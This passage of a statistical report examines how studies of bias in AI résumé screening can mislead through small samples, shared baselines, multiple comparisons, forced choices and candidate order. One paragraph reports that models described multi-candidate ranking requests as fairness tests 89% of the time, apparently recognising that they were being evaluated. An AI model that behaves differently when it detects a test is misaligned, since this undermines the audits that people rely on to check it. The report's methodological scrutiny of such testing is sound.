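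Both methods understate uncertainty when there are few clusters. A simple safeguard is to average the gap for each résumé and analyse those averages as the data. In the example, this gives four averages with a standard error of 1.47. The usual multiplier of 1.96 also has to rise, to 3.18 for four résumés and 4.30 for three. Even with these adjustments, three résumés cannot represent a labour market.

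If the same names appear on many résumés, the results are clustered by name as well as by résumé. After averaging any repeated runs, a tester can add the variance clustered by résumé to the variance clustered by name pair, then subtract the ordinary variance, which the sum counts twice.

### Three million comparisons and 27 tests

A much-cited study shows how hard it can be to tell how much evidence a large test contains. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) put 80 first names on 554 résumés and compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They used three embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. For each job, they selected the 10% of résumés most similar to the description. Each model compared nearly 40,000 combinations of résumé and job, or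 about three million when every résumé appears under all 80 names (calculation added here).

They then combined these results into one test for each model and occupation, or 3 × 9 = 27 tests for each comparison between groups. Men's names had a significant advantage in 51.9% of the gender tests (14 of 27) and women's names in 11.1% (three of 27). White names had the advantage in 85.1% of the race tests and Black names in 8.6%. The 8.6% is puzzling, because it would be 2.3 of 27 tests. No test favoured Black men's names over white men's.

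These percentages are shares of tests, and they don't measure how large the gaps were. An advantage of one percentage point counts the same as an advantage of thirty if both are significant. Wilson and Caliskan write that Black men's names were "selected 0% of the time" in that last comparison, which a reader could easily take to mean that the software chose no Black men.

The 27 tests are also not independent. They all use the same 80 names with one surname, Williams, and the three tests for an occupation share its résumés and job descriptions. At least two of the three models derive from the same Mistral model. The chi-square test that the researchers used within each model and occupation also assumes independent selections. In the smallest occupations, the selected résumés came from about 1,600 copies, made by putting 80 names on only 20 résumés. The test could be too strict because a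 strong résumé is likely to be selected under most of its names, which evens out the groups. It could also be too lenient because any effect of a particular name recurs across every résumé and job.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), which re-analyses the data, notes that the original study reported averages over the job descriptions. Results for each job would have shown more clearly how widely the gaps vary.

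To mirror the American population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large body of text as the Black names. If the models favour common names, every white name benefits. Even thousands of names chosen this way would not separate the effect of race from the effect of name frequency, because the formula's second term covers only random differences between names.

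Even so, about 23 of the 27 tests went in the same direction, which is real evidence about these models, names and résumés. It is much weaker evidence about screeners in general than one would expect from three million comparisons.

### A gap that depends on the occupation

*Automating inequality?*, a Bocconi University study published in *PNAS* in November 2026, had six language models write résumés for men and women, then score them and suggest salaries. The main experiment produced 35,280 résumés across 98 occupations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). The average gap in screening scores between men and women was close to zero.

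That average combined gaps in opposite directions, as the models tended to score women lower in occupations where women are a minority and men lower where men are. In comments collected in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School puts the difference at about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower.

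He concludes that auditors should test each occupation separately, because an audit based on averages would approve a system that should fail. He is right in principle, but testing this way takes far more data. The study's 35,280 résumés come to 60 for each combination of occupation and model (35,280/(98 × 6)). This report's calculations below assume that half of the 60 were women's, that the models screened each résumé once and that half passed.

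| Résumés compared | Men and women | Standard error | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One occupation, one model | 30 and 30 | 12.9 points | 36 points |
| One occupation, six models | 180 and 180 | 5.3 points | 15 points |

Under these assumptions, detecting a 4.8-point gap takes about 3,400 résumés, or the résumés from nine or ten occupations combined. Detecting a gap of that size in each of the 98 occupations separately would take about 334,000. Matched pairs would reduce these numbers considerably. But the researchers' plan, registered in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), included a third group of résumés with no stated gender, which would leave fewer for the comparison.

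Testing whether the gap changes with the share of women in an occupation takes less data, since a single trend line uses all 98 occupations. The occupations are then the clusters, so another thousand résumés for truck drivers wouldn't make the estimated trend much more precise. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found the same pattern in more than 14,000 invented Mexican CVs. Women's CVs scored higher for truck driving when presented as men's, and men's CVs scored higher for nursing when presented as women's. Their study covers only six occupational categories, so it would be weak evidence for a trend by itself, but it agrees with the 98-occupation study.

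The models tested are also a sample, and six is a small sample from which to generalize to untested screeners. Bot Mutiny reports that the Bocconi results varied by model and by whether the prompt stated the applicant's gender or only implied it with a name.

### New prompts and rewritten résumés

Results also vary with the wording of the prompt. If a tester uses *P* different prompts, the formula needs an extra term, (variance between prompts)/*P*, and most tests use only one prompt.

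Gan and colleagues measured how much this can matter, though with stereotyped statements rather than résumés. They collected answers to 200 statements in 360 versions of the prompt, which varied the task, the model's assigned role, the perspective and the tone. They averaged all the results for each of eight models to get its reference score. Then they simulated small audits, all using 200 answers per model, and checked how far each audit's score was from the reference score.

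An audit that used one prompt for all 200 statements had an average error of 10.63 percentage points. The error fell to 1.86 points with 200 random combinations of prompt and statement, and to 1.75 with answers divided evenly among 18 types of prompt. Single-prompt audits ranked two models in the wrong order 20.6% of the time, compared with about 5% for the other two designs. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from varying the prompt rather than from balancing the prompt types.

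The benefit in a hiring test would probably be smaller. The prompts in *BiAxisBias* differed greatly, and some were deliberately negative or indignant, whereas employers' instructions are likely to be more alike. The reference score also weights each type of prompt equally, and nobody knows which prompts employers use most. When Gan and colleagues changed only the wording of a question, the answers to three versions were inconsistent 10.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for three identical questions. Wording therefore mattered, but more than half of that inconsistency would probably have appeared even with identical wording.

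*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tests whether a résumé's presentation affects its score. The researchers invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates for each. They wrote every résumé in five ways: as bullet points, with padding, as paragraphs, in AI-polished prose, and with layout errors like those that appear when software extracts text from a file. An automatic check discarded five résumés in which the facts had changed. Small open models then scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of candidates for the same job.

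Rewriting changed the results of 28.5% to 45.6% of these comparisons, depending on the model. A version of Llama-3.1-8B was the best at identifying the stronger candidate, doing so 78.1% of the time, yet rewriting changed the results of 29.6% of its comparisons. For one weaker model, layout errors changed the results of 47.2% of comparisons and padding changed 25.2%.

These rates somewhat overstate the harm. In each occupation, three of the 15 possible pairs compared candidates of the same level, whose order a small change in score can easily reverse. A tie that became a narrow lead also counted as a change. Chen and Xiao report no same-résumé control, so some of the changes may be run-to-run noise. They sensibly treat the intervals from their cluster bootstrap over occupations as exploratory, because there are only 17 occupations.

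The study didn't vary names, so its results don't show whether the gap between names depends on how a résumé is presented. It might, because a rewrite can move a candidate towards or away from the cut-off, where a name is more likely to change the decision. A name test should therefore include résumés in several styles. Five versions of one career still belong to one cluster, so a tester with 20 careers, each in five styles, should report 20 candidates, not 100.

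## False and exaggerated findings in small tests

A test with few runs usually misses a small gap. Any gap it does find may be a false alarm, and a real one will probably look larger than it is. The first experiment in Kevin Webster's *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) illustrates both problems. It has many runs for a test done through chat websites, but very few per comparison.

### Eight chatbots and three résumés

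Webster tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. Five of the eight also offered a slower model that reasons for longer, which made 13 models in total. He labels each one "fast" or "slow". The models date from mid-2025 or earlier (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, for example), so the results are now more useful for learning about test methods than for judging current chatbots.

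He wrote three résumés: a strong candidate for finance director at PepsiCo's snacks division, a reasonable one for a human resources (HR) manager, and a weak one for senior vice president in American Express's fraud division. Three recruiters agreed on that order, with average scores of 76, 55 and 33. He made copies of each résumé with names signalling six groups (Black, Hispanic or white, and male or female), plus a version marked "Name Redacted". The models rated every copy from 1 to 100.

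Webster chose chat websites because managers can use them without the checks that come with buying a hiring tool. He put realism first and accepted that the results might not apply to APIs or vendors' products. In the first version he wrote that the method simulated a hiring manager's real workflow, but he later softened this claim.

The number of ratings per résumé and model is unclear. The text describes 18 names submitted three times each and a nameless version submitted six times, which gives 18 × 3 + 6 = 60. But the paper lists 24 first names, four for each group, which gives 24 × 3 + 6 = 78. The statistics fit 78. The test comparing the three résumés has 231 degrees of freedom (the number of ratings minus the number of résumés), so it used 234 ratings, or 78 for each résumé.

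The paper labels its tests of race and gender with 102 degrees of freedom, which would require 108 named ratings per résumé instead of 72. The label is probably a mistake, because the paper reports a *p*-value of 0.023 for one of these tests, and by this report's calculation 72 ratings would give 0.0225, while 108 would give 0.021. Each group therefore seems to have had 12 ratings per résumé and model, and the nameless version six. The whole experiment had 78 × 3 × 13 = 3,042 ratings, or about 100 hours of work at two minutes each.

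Webster compared each group's average with the average for résumés without names. Gemini-fast rated the weak résumé 8 to 24 points lower when it had a name, while Claude-fast rated the finance résumé 3 to 6 points higher. He found no single direction of bias, and the results varied by platform, résumé and group.

Two of the tables appear to contain errors. One gives the average difference from the nameless version for each race. Its Black and Hispanic columns are identical in all 39 rows, although their *p*-values differ. The Black column matches the detailed results for the six groups, so the Hispanic column is probably a copy of it. For DeepSeek-slow and the fraud résumé, the table gives −3.6 for Hispanic names, but the detailed results average −14.05. Both the first version and the later revision contain this error. Another table shows a highly significant gender effect in Grok-fast for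 two résumés whose scores did not vary, according to the other tables.

### 234 comparisons

Testing 13 models on three résumés, with names from six groups, gives 234 comparisons with a nameless version. If names had no effect, about 12 of these would still be significant at the 5% level (234 × 0.05 = 11.7).

Webster corrected for the 18 comparisons within each model, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/18 = 0.0028. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a given model to about 5%. Across all 13 models, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1 − 0.95¹³ = 49%, if the models' errors are independent. Correcting for all 234 comparisons would require a threshold of 0.05/234 = 0.0002. The paper reports its smallest *p*-values only as "< 0.001", so its tables don't show how many results would meet that threshold.

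Even so, chance alone can't explain this many significant results. By this report's count, 62 of the 234 comparisons are significant at the 5% level, and 14 pass Webster's stricter threshold of 0.0028, where chance would produce fewer than one (234 × 0.0028 = 0.65). Webster also lists Claude-fast on the HR résumé and ChatGPT-slow on the finance résumé as passing in his text, but the table shows no *p*-value below 0.01 for either.

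The 62 results are heavily clustered. Eight of the 39 combinations of model and résumé account for 42 of them, and in each of those eight at least four groups moved in the same direction. This may be partly because all six groups are compared with the same baseline.

### Six groups, one baseline

Gemini-fast gave the nameless HR résumé an average score of 84.0 over six runs, with a standard deviation of 8.3. The standard error of that average is 8.3/√6 = 3.4 points. With only six ratings, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors on either side of the average, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to 93. The last column of this table, calculated for this report, shows how the results would change if the true average were 79.

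| Group | Average rating | Difference from 84 | Difference from 79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 78.0 | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Black men | 78.7 | −5.3 | −0.3 |
| Hispanic women | 79.2 | −4.8 | +0.2 |
| Hispanic men | 80.7 | −3.3 | +1.7 |
| White women | 78.6 | −5.4 | −0.4 |
| White men | 69.1 | −14.9 | −9.9 |

Gemini-fast seems to penalize every name when the baseline is 84, but five of the six penalties almost disappear when the baseline is 79, and only the low score for white men remains.

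The baseline matters this much because it has the fewest ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of *s*, the variance of each difference is:

*s*²/12 + *s*²/6 = *s*²/4

The nameless version contributes *s*²/6, or two-thirds of the total, so the six differences are strongly correlated (0.67) even if the groups' own ratings are unrelated. Among 39 baselines, about two will be off by two standard errors or more by chance. When a baseline is off by exactly two standard errors, each of its six comparisons has about a 20% chance of a false alarm, and any false alarms will be in the same direction.

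The nameless version should have had more ratings than any group. For a fixed total number of ratings, comparisons with the nameless version are most precise when it gets √6 times as many ratings as each of the six groups. With 12 ratings per group, that is about 29, which would reduce the standard error of each difference from 0.50*s* to 0.34*s*.

Gemini-fast rated the weak fraud résumé 18 points lower on average with a name than without one. The standard error of the no-name baseline was only 2.5 points, so the difference is almost certainly real and not the result of an unlucky baseline, but the names may not have caused it.

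Timing is another possible cause. Webster finished all the first submissions before starting the second, and all the second before the third. Scores changed significantly between these batches in 13 of the 39 combinations. ChatGPT-slow's ratings of the named finance résumés fell by 7.7 points from the first batch to the third, but its six nameless ratings had a standard deviation of only 1.3. If those six had been spread evenly over the batches and had fallen in the same way, their standard deviation would have been at least 3.4 (calculated here), so they may have come mostly from the first batch. In that case, a general decline in scores would look like a penalty for having a name. All six named groups scored 3 to 7 points below the nameless version.

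### Named and nameless résumés

Even a precise difference from the nameless version doesn't measure discrimination between groups. On the fraud résumé, Gemini-fast rated white men 21.4 points below the nameless version and Black men 18.8 points below. The gap between the two groups is only 2.6 points, in favour of Black men, even though both penalties look severe. Employers who choose between named applicants need to know that gap, because the larger differences matter mainly to an employer who removes only some applicants' names.

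The words "Name Redacted" on the nameless résumé may also affect a model's ratings, since they could suggest a formal blind review or just an odd file. Webster interprets Gemini-fast's lower ratings of named résumés as a reaction to the presence of a name, but he can't rule out that the redaction raised the score of the nameless one.

A significant result for only one group doesn't show that the group differs from the others. Webster writes that Gemini-slow penalized only Black men on the HR résumé. Black men scored 6.4 points below the nameless version (*p* = 0.02) and white men scored 1.6 points below it (*p* = 0.58), a gap of 4.8 points. This report's estimate of the gap's standard error, based on the published effect sizes, is about 3 points, so the gap isn't significant.

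### An effect size of 6.9

The paper's most dramatic result is a Cohen's *d* of 6.9, for the HR résumé under white men's names in Le Chat's fast model. Cohen's *d* measures effect size as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

The difference behind it was 6.3 points on a scale of 100. The nameless résumé averaged 91.3 with a standard deviation of 1.6, and the white men averaged 85.0. The published figures fit if all twelve of the white men's ratings were exactly 85 (reconstructed here). The pooled standard deviation is then:

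√[(5 × 1.63² + 11 × 0²)/16] = 0.91

and *d* = 6.33/0.91 = 6.9. By comparison, Gemini-fast rated the fraud résumé 23.8 points lower under Hispanic women's names, and there *d* was only 2.5. The difference was nearly four times as large, but the effect size was less than half, because Gemini's ratings varied more.

Webster notes in the later revision of *Fairness Is Not Enough* that near-identical ratings can turn a moderate difference into a very large *d*. The usual benchmarks for *d*, which divides the difference by the standard deviation, also fit this kind of data poorly. In most psychology studies, the standard deviation reflects how much people differ from one another, but here it reflects how much a chatbot's ratings vary across readings of nearly the same document. A perfectly consistent model would give an infinite *d* for a difference of one point.

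A difference in points is easier to interpret, especially when compared with the differences between candidates. Le Chat's fast model rated the HR résumé 12.1 points above the fraud résumé when neither had a name. The 6.3-point difference is about half that, so it could matter to an applicant near a cut-off. But it comes from a single résumé and may not apply to others.

### How significance exaggerates

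Small tests also exaggerate real gaps, because only large estimates reach significance. Suppose the true gap between a group and the nameless version is 2 points and the standard deviation of ratings is 5. With 12 ratings against six, the standard error is:

5 × √(1/12 + 1/6) = 2.5 points

With 18 ratings in total, a difference has to be at least 2.12 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. The standard error here is 2.5 points, so the difference has to be at least 2.12 × 2.5 = 5.3 points. The true gap is only 2 points, so a test of this size will either miss it or overstate it.

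A statistically significant estimate that exaggerates the size of the true effect is called a type M error, for magnitude, in *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014). The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. A significant estimate in the wrong direction is a type S error, for sign.

In the table, the exaggeration shrinks as the number of ratings grows. These calculations, made for this report, treat the standard deviation of 5 as known to simplify working out the chance of a significant result.

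| Ratings in the two groups | Smallest significant gap | Chance of significance | Average significant gap | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 6 | 5.3 | 10% | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| 24 and 24 | 2.9 | 27% | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 50 and 50 | 2.0 | 51% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 and 100 | 1.4 | 80% | 2.2 | 1.1 |

In the smallest design, nine out of ten tests would miss the gap, and the tenth would overestimate it by a factor of about three. About one in 50 significant results would also have the wrong sign. Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but makes the exaggeration worse, because estimates must be even larger to reach significance.

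Webster's results for DeepSeek-slow and the fraud résumé show the same selection. Four groups scored significantly below the nameless version, by 12.0 to 16.0 points, while the other two differences, 7.2 and 0.0 points, weren't significant. The four significant differences average 14.0 points, and all six average 10.6. A summary that mentions only significant results would overstate the average difference by about a third, even if every rating were accurate.

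Reporting every estimate with its interval avoids this selection. A tester who finds a striking gap can also repeat that comparison and use only the new ratings. If the standard deviation is 5, detecting a 2-point gap with 80% power takes 2 × 5² × 7.85/2² = 98 ratings in each group. Collecting these ratings by hand would take about six and a half hours, much less time than Webster's original experiment took.

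### What Webster's ratings do support

Subtracting one named group's result from another's cancels out the baseline. Webster's tables allow this for all 39 combinations of model and résumé, and the differences, calculated for this report, are clearer than his comparisons with the nameless version.

| Comparison | First group higher | Second group higher | Equal | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
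| Women and men | 31 | 5 | 3 | 0.9 points |
| White and Black | 18 | 19 | 2 | −0.2 points |

Women's names scored slightly higher on average in 12 of the 13 models. Excluding the impossible results for Grok-fast, ten of Webster's own direct tests showed a significant gender difference, all in favour of women, where chance would produce about two. Only three showed a significant race difference, which is close to what chance would produce.

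The experiment contains evidence of a consistent gender gap, which matches the moderately higher ratings for women that Gaebler and colleagues found through the API. But the gap averages less than one point on a 100-point scale, and all 13 models rated the same three résumés under the same 24 first names. The experiment contains no comparable evidence of a consistent gap between white and Black names, although a test this small could easily miss one.

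Ratings of identical submissions vary by much more than the average gender gap. Gemini-slow's six ratings of the nameless fraud résumé averaged 33.3 with a standard deviation of 9.8. At that standard deviation, two identical applications would typically differ by around 10 points or more, since their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 9.8 = 13.9. Six ratings give only a rough estimate, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 6 to 24 if the ratings follow a bell curve, but even the lower end is several times the average gender gap.

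In the first version, Webster went further and wrote that a candidate who averaged 75 could plausibly receive anything from 53 to 97. He got that range by applying the percentage variation for the weak résumé to a higher score. But Gemini-slow's standard deviation for the strong finance résumé was only 0.8 points, so the variation doesn't grow in proportion to the score. Webster dropped this example in the later revision.

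Some models were much steadier. Copilot-fast gave the nameless fraud résumé 62 all six times, and Grok-fast gave it 92 all six times. (Steadiness is no proof of good judgement, since Webster's second experiment found that Grok-fast could barely tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience.)

The revision adds a measure of reliability, the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement between repeated ratings. Gemini-slow scores 0.95, or "excellent", despite its noisy ratings of the weak résumé. The measure pools all three résumés, and Gemini-slow's scores for them differed so widely that the noise within each looks small by comparison. Webster's conclusion that the demographic differences can't be due to noise alone doesn't follow from such figures, because a model can reliably separate a strong résumé from a weak one and still be too noisy to reveal a 2-point effect of a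 name.

Scores also depended heavily on the model version. Gemini's fast version gave the nameless fraud résumé an average of 62.5, and its slow version gave it 33.3. The averages for ChatGPT's fast and slow versions were 65.8 and 43.3. Differences of 29 and 22 points are far too large to be due to chance, even with only six ratings per version.

### Ten rankings per disability

A small test can be informative when the effect is large. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT, running GPT-4, rank two versions of a researcher's CV for a real job. One version had four extra items related to disability, including an award and a scholarship. They tested six such versions, each for a different disability or for disability in general, and ran each comparison ten times.

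The extra items were achievements, so a fair screener should have put the longer CV first at least half the time. ChatGPT did so in only 15 of the 60 runs. A fair coin tossed 60 times would give a split at least as uneven as 45 to 15 about once in 7,000 tries (calculation added here), so 60 runs were plenty to distinguish this result from chance for this CV and this job.

Ten runs are far too few to support a conclusion about any one disability. The CV that mentioned depression came first in two of ten runs, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven 11% of the time. Only splits of nine to one or ten to nil are significant at the 5% level. If the true rate at which the disability CV came first were 25% for every disability, a ten-run test would reach significance about 24% of the time. In those significant tests, the disability CV would come first in only 8% of runs on average, which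 would exaggerate its disadvantage, measured from an even split, by a factor of about 1.7.

The researchers also tried a customized version of GPT-4 with instructions to avoid disability bias. It ranked the disability CV first in 37 of 60 runs, a large improvement overall, but the depression version still came first in only two of ten runs. That might mean the instructions don't work for depression, or it might be chance. All 120 runs used one person's CV and one job, so even the clear overall result may not hold for other applicants.

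## Large tests of an artificial task

Gao and colleagues tested 24,024 pairs per model, enough to avoid the main problems of small tests. Their 95% intervals for race gaps extend no more than half a point either side of the estimate. But the task was much simpler than screening real applicants, which a larger sample can't fix.

### Results for fourteen models

The first test used about 6,000 entry-level postings from a commercial database, chosen from firms like those in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues. It had four matched pairs for each posting. A second test compared men's and women's names on 48,048 pairs per model.

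In the table, positive gaps favour white names over Black names, or men over women. Gaps are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The "yes" column comes from the race test.

| Model | Release | Answered "yes" | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | +1.92 (1.71 to 2.13) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | −5.80 (−6.12 to −5.48) |
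| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 (−2.04 to −1.65) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 (−1.18 to −0.52) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2024 | 46% | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 (−0.59 to −0.23) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) | −0.53 (−0.72 to −0.34) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | −0.03 (−0.29 to 0.22) |
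| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | −0.68 (−0.93 to −0.43) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 (−2.41 to −1.82) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 (−0.85 to −0.42) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | +0.11 (−0.14 to 0.35) |
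| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 (−0.34 to −0.03) |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 (−0.91 to −0.43) |

(The release dates are the paper's. The one for Claude Haiku 4.5 is probably a mistake for October 2025.)

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names. Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names, although the results for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are not significant after correcting for fourteen tests. The other four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men, while ten of the other twelve favoured women.

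Most of the gaps are small, but Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap is not. The model advanced only a quarter of candidates, so a gap of 5.8 points means it advanced about 28% of the women and 22% of the men. The men's rate is 0.79 times the women's (calculated here), just under the four-fifths threshold that American agencies apply to real applicants.

GPT-oss-120b's results look odd. It advanced 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same kind of profiles and the same prompt. Gao and colleagues don't explain this 32-point difference in a model whose measured race gap was 0.16. The model was also inconsistent within the race test. Among pairs in which at least one copy of the profile advanced, the two copies got different answers about 60% of the time, compared with 4% for Gemma-4-31B (calculated here from the published counts).

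The intervals come from resampling whole postings, which accounts for the four pairs that share each posting. The resampling doesn't account for the reuse of names from a limited list, so the intervals may be too narrow for conclusions about names in general.

### A single model from 2023

Gao and colleagues present their main finding as a reversal between generations of models, from favouring white names in 2023 to neutrality or favouring Black names later. However, only one of the fourteen models dates from 2023. The 24,024 pairs measure that model's behaviour precisely, but other models from that year might have behaved differently.

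Even GPT-3.5 doesn't always favour white names. In the teacher study, it tended to rate Black candidates higher than white ones. It also advanced 91% of candidates in the newer test, more than any other model.

The paper also reports that race and gender gaps are positively correlated across models, and suggests a common cause in post-training. The correlation depends on the same single model, GPT-3.5-turbo. It is 0.31 across the thirteen models with both results, but −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo (calculated for this report).

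Comparing models before and after post-training is a better test of the explanation. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) did this for ten models. Each version of each model chose which of two candidates to call back for a vacancy, 121,600 times. On average, post-training moved the race gap about 1.5 points towards Black candidates, but nearly all of this came from two models. Gemma 3's gap against Black candidates fell from 7.1 points to 0.2, and Granite 4 went from 6.5 points against them to 1.0 in their favour.

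Post-training can therefore produce the kind of change that Gao and colleagues propose, but often doesn't. Bone and colleagues found the clearest effect on age, with eight of the ten models becoming less likely to choose older candidates. A test of only race and gender would miss this effect.

### What the task left out

Gao and colleagues simplified nearly every part of screening. Each candidate was a set of labelled data fields, without a résumé's prose or layout, and the job posting gave only a few facts and no duties or requirements. The researchers used a single prompt throughout, asked for one-word answers, and set the temperature to zero. They also turned off the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 models can do before answering.

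These choices make the models easy to compare and the answers easy to count. But without information about what a job requires, a model can't assess whether a candidate is suitable and has to set its own standard. That may be partly why the share of yes answers ranged from 13% to 91%.

A simplification that changes the gap creates an error that more pairs can't remove. Suppose the simplified task shifts the measured gap by 1 point from its value in real use. For a model with GPT-3.5-turbo's share of discordant pairs, the standard error is 0.76 points with 1,000 pairs and 0.16 with 24,024. The typical total error (the root mean square, calculated here) combines the two:

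- with 1,000 pairs: √(1² + 0.76²) = 1.26 points
- with 24,024 pairs: √(1² + 0.16²) = 1.01 points

The extra 23,000 pairs reduce the error by only a fifth, and no number of pairs can bring it below 1 point. The extra pairs also narrow the 95% interval to about 0.3 points on either side of the estimate, so the interval would almost never include the true value.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current models to test for name bias, and part of the test produced a false gap. When they reworded the prompt that asked for a rating from 1 to 5, one version seemed to put Black names 0.32 points below white ones, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.42. The schedule that matched names to applications caused this gap by giving Black names weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for white names. On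 applications that both groups shared, the new wording changed the gap by only 0.01 points. A larger sample with the same schedule would have made the false gap look even more certain.

### Forced choices and ties

Many tests show a model two or more candidates together and ask which is best. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) examined how the rules of such a comparison affect the result. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and varied only a section on community activities and interests, which hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine models made 41,717 comparisons, some under a rule that forbade ties.

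When the models had to choose, they appeared to select candidates from minority backgrounds at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, less than half the four-fifths threshold. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, the disparity disappeared, and seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time. In a separate test, the models scored each résumé on its own from 0 to 100, and any effect of ethnicity shared across the models was smaller than 0.13 points.

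A forced choice can turn a tiny preference into a large disparity because it records which candidate the model prefers but not by how much. A model that always scored one candidate 80.1 and the other 80.0 would always choose the higher-scoring one. The choice can also depend on other features of the comparison. The models in this study mostly chose whichever résumé came first, and they preferred résumés with the extra section to those without it.

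Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious, and it is certainly misleading as a measure of how differently the models value the candidates. But an employer with one interview slot left also has to choose one candidate, and a slight preference could then decide who gets it. A test should allow ties if the employer's own process does.

Allowing ties can also make a test uninformative. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one application under different names, the models tied all four every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. The models may also have recognised the request as a test. When asked in a separate session what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They never described requests with a single application that way, so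 sending the two copies separately, as Gao and colleagues did, has an advantage.

To get around this, Vohra and Ravikiran also built sets of four candidates with different qualifications and rotated the names so each race had the same share of strong and weak applications. The models then ranked the candidates without ties and described only 2% of the sets as fairness tests. The rankings showed no clear racial gap.

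### Candidate order and answer format

In the same rankings, the first candidate listed gained about 0.11 positions, roughly as much as any demographic effect in the study. (The summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* attributes an effect of this size to the switch between rating and ranking. In the paper itself, it comes from the order of the candidates.)

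The effect can be much larger when a model compares only two candidates. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for jobs in 70 professions. He then swapped the names and asked again. Over 30,690 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the first candidate listed 63.5% of the time. When they rated the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, the difference between men's and women's ratings was negligible.

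If a tester always listed the white candidate first, a model with this preference for the first position would choose white candidates 63.5% of the time even if it ignored race. The ratio of selection rates would be 36.5/63.5 = 0.57 (calculated here), and repeating the test would not correct it. Showing each pair in both orders cancels a simple preference like this. Randomizing the order also removes it on average, but adds noise.

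The order effect can favor the later candidate, so a tester can't safely correct for it by assuming that the first has the advantage. In *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), all four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, 58% more often in the case of Nemotron-3-Ultra. Two of the models chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, it did best when listed last.

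One study used 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and created known differences between candidates by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones. It compared six answer formats: yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. Of the three formats that gave a résumé a single overall verdict, the score from 0 to 100 changed most often when the qualifications changed, followed by the grade and then yes or no.

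Yes-or-no answers can miss large differences in a model's scores. In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineer an average score of 72.0. When the researchers removed three required qualifications, the score fell to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. For that model and job, a name could have lowered the score by as much without changing any yes-or-no answer. Gao and colleagues used yes-or-no answers, so the small gaps they found don't rule out larger differences in how the models evaluated the candidates.

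Scores from different models weren't interchangeable either. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no answers ranged from 53 to 73, so an employer who switched models without changing the cut-off could advance a very different share of applicants.

### The dispute over Bloomberg's test

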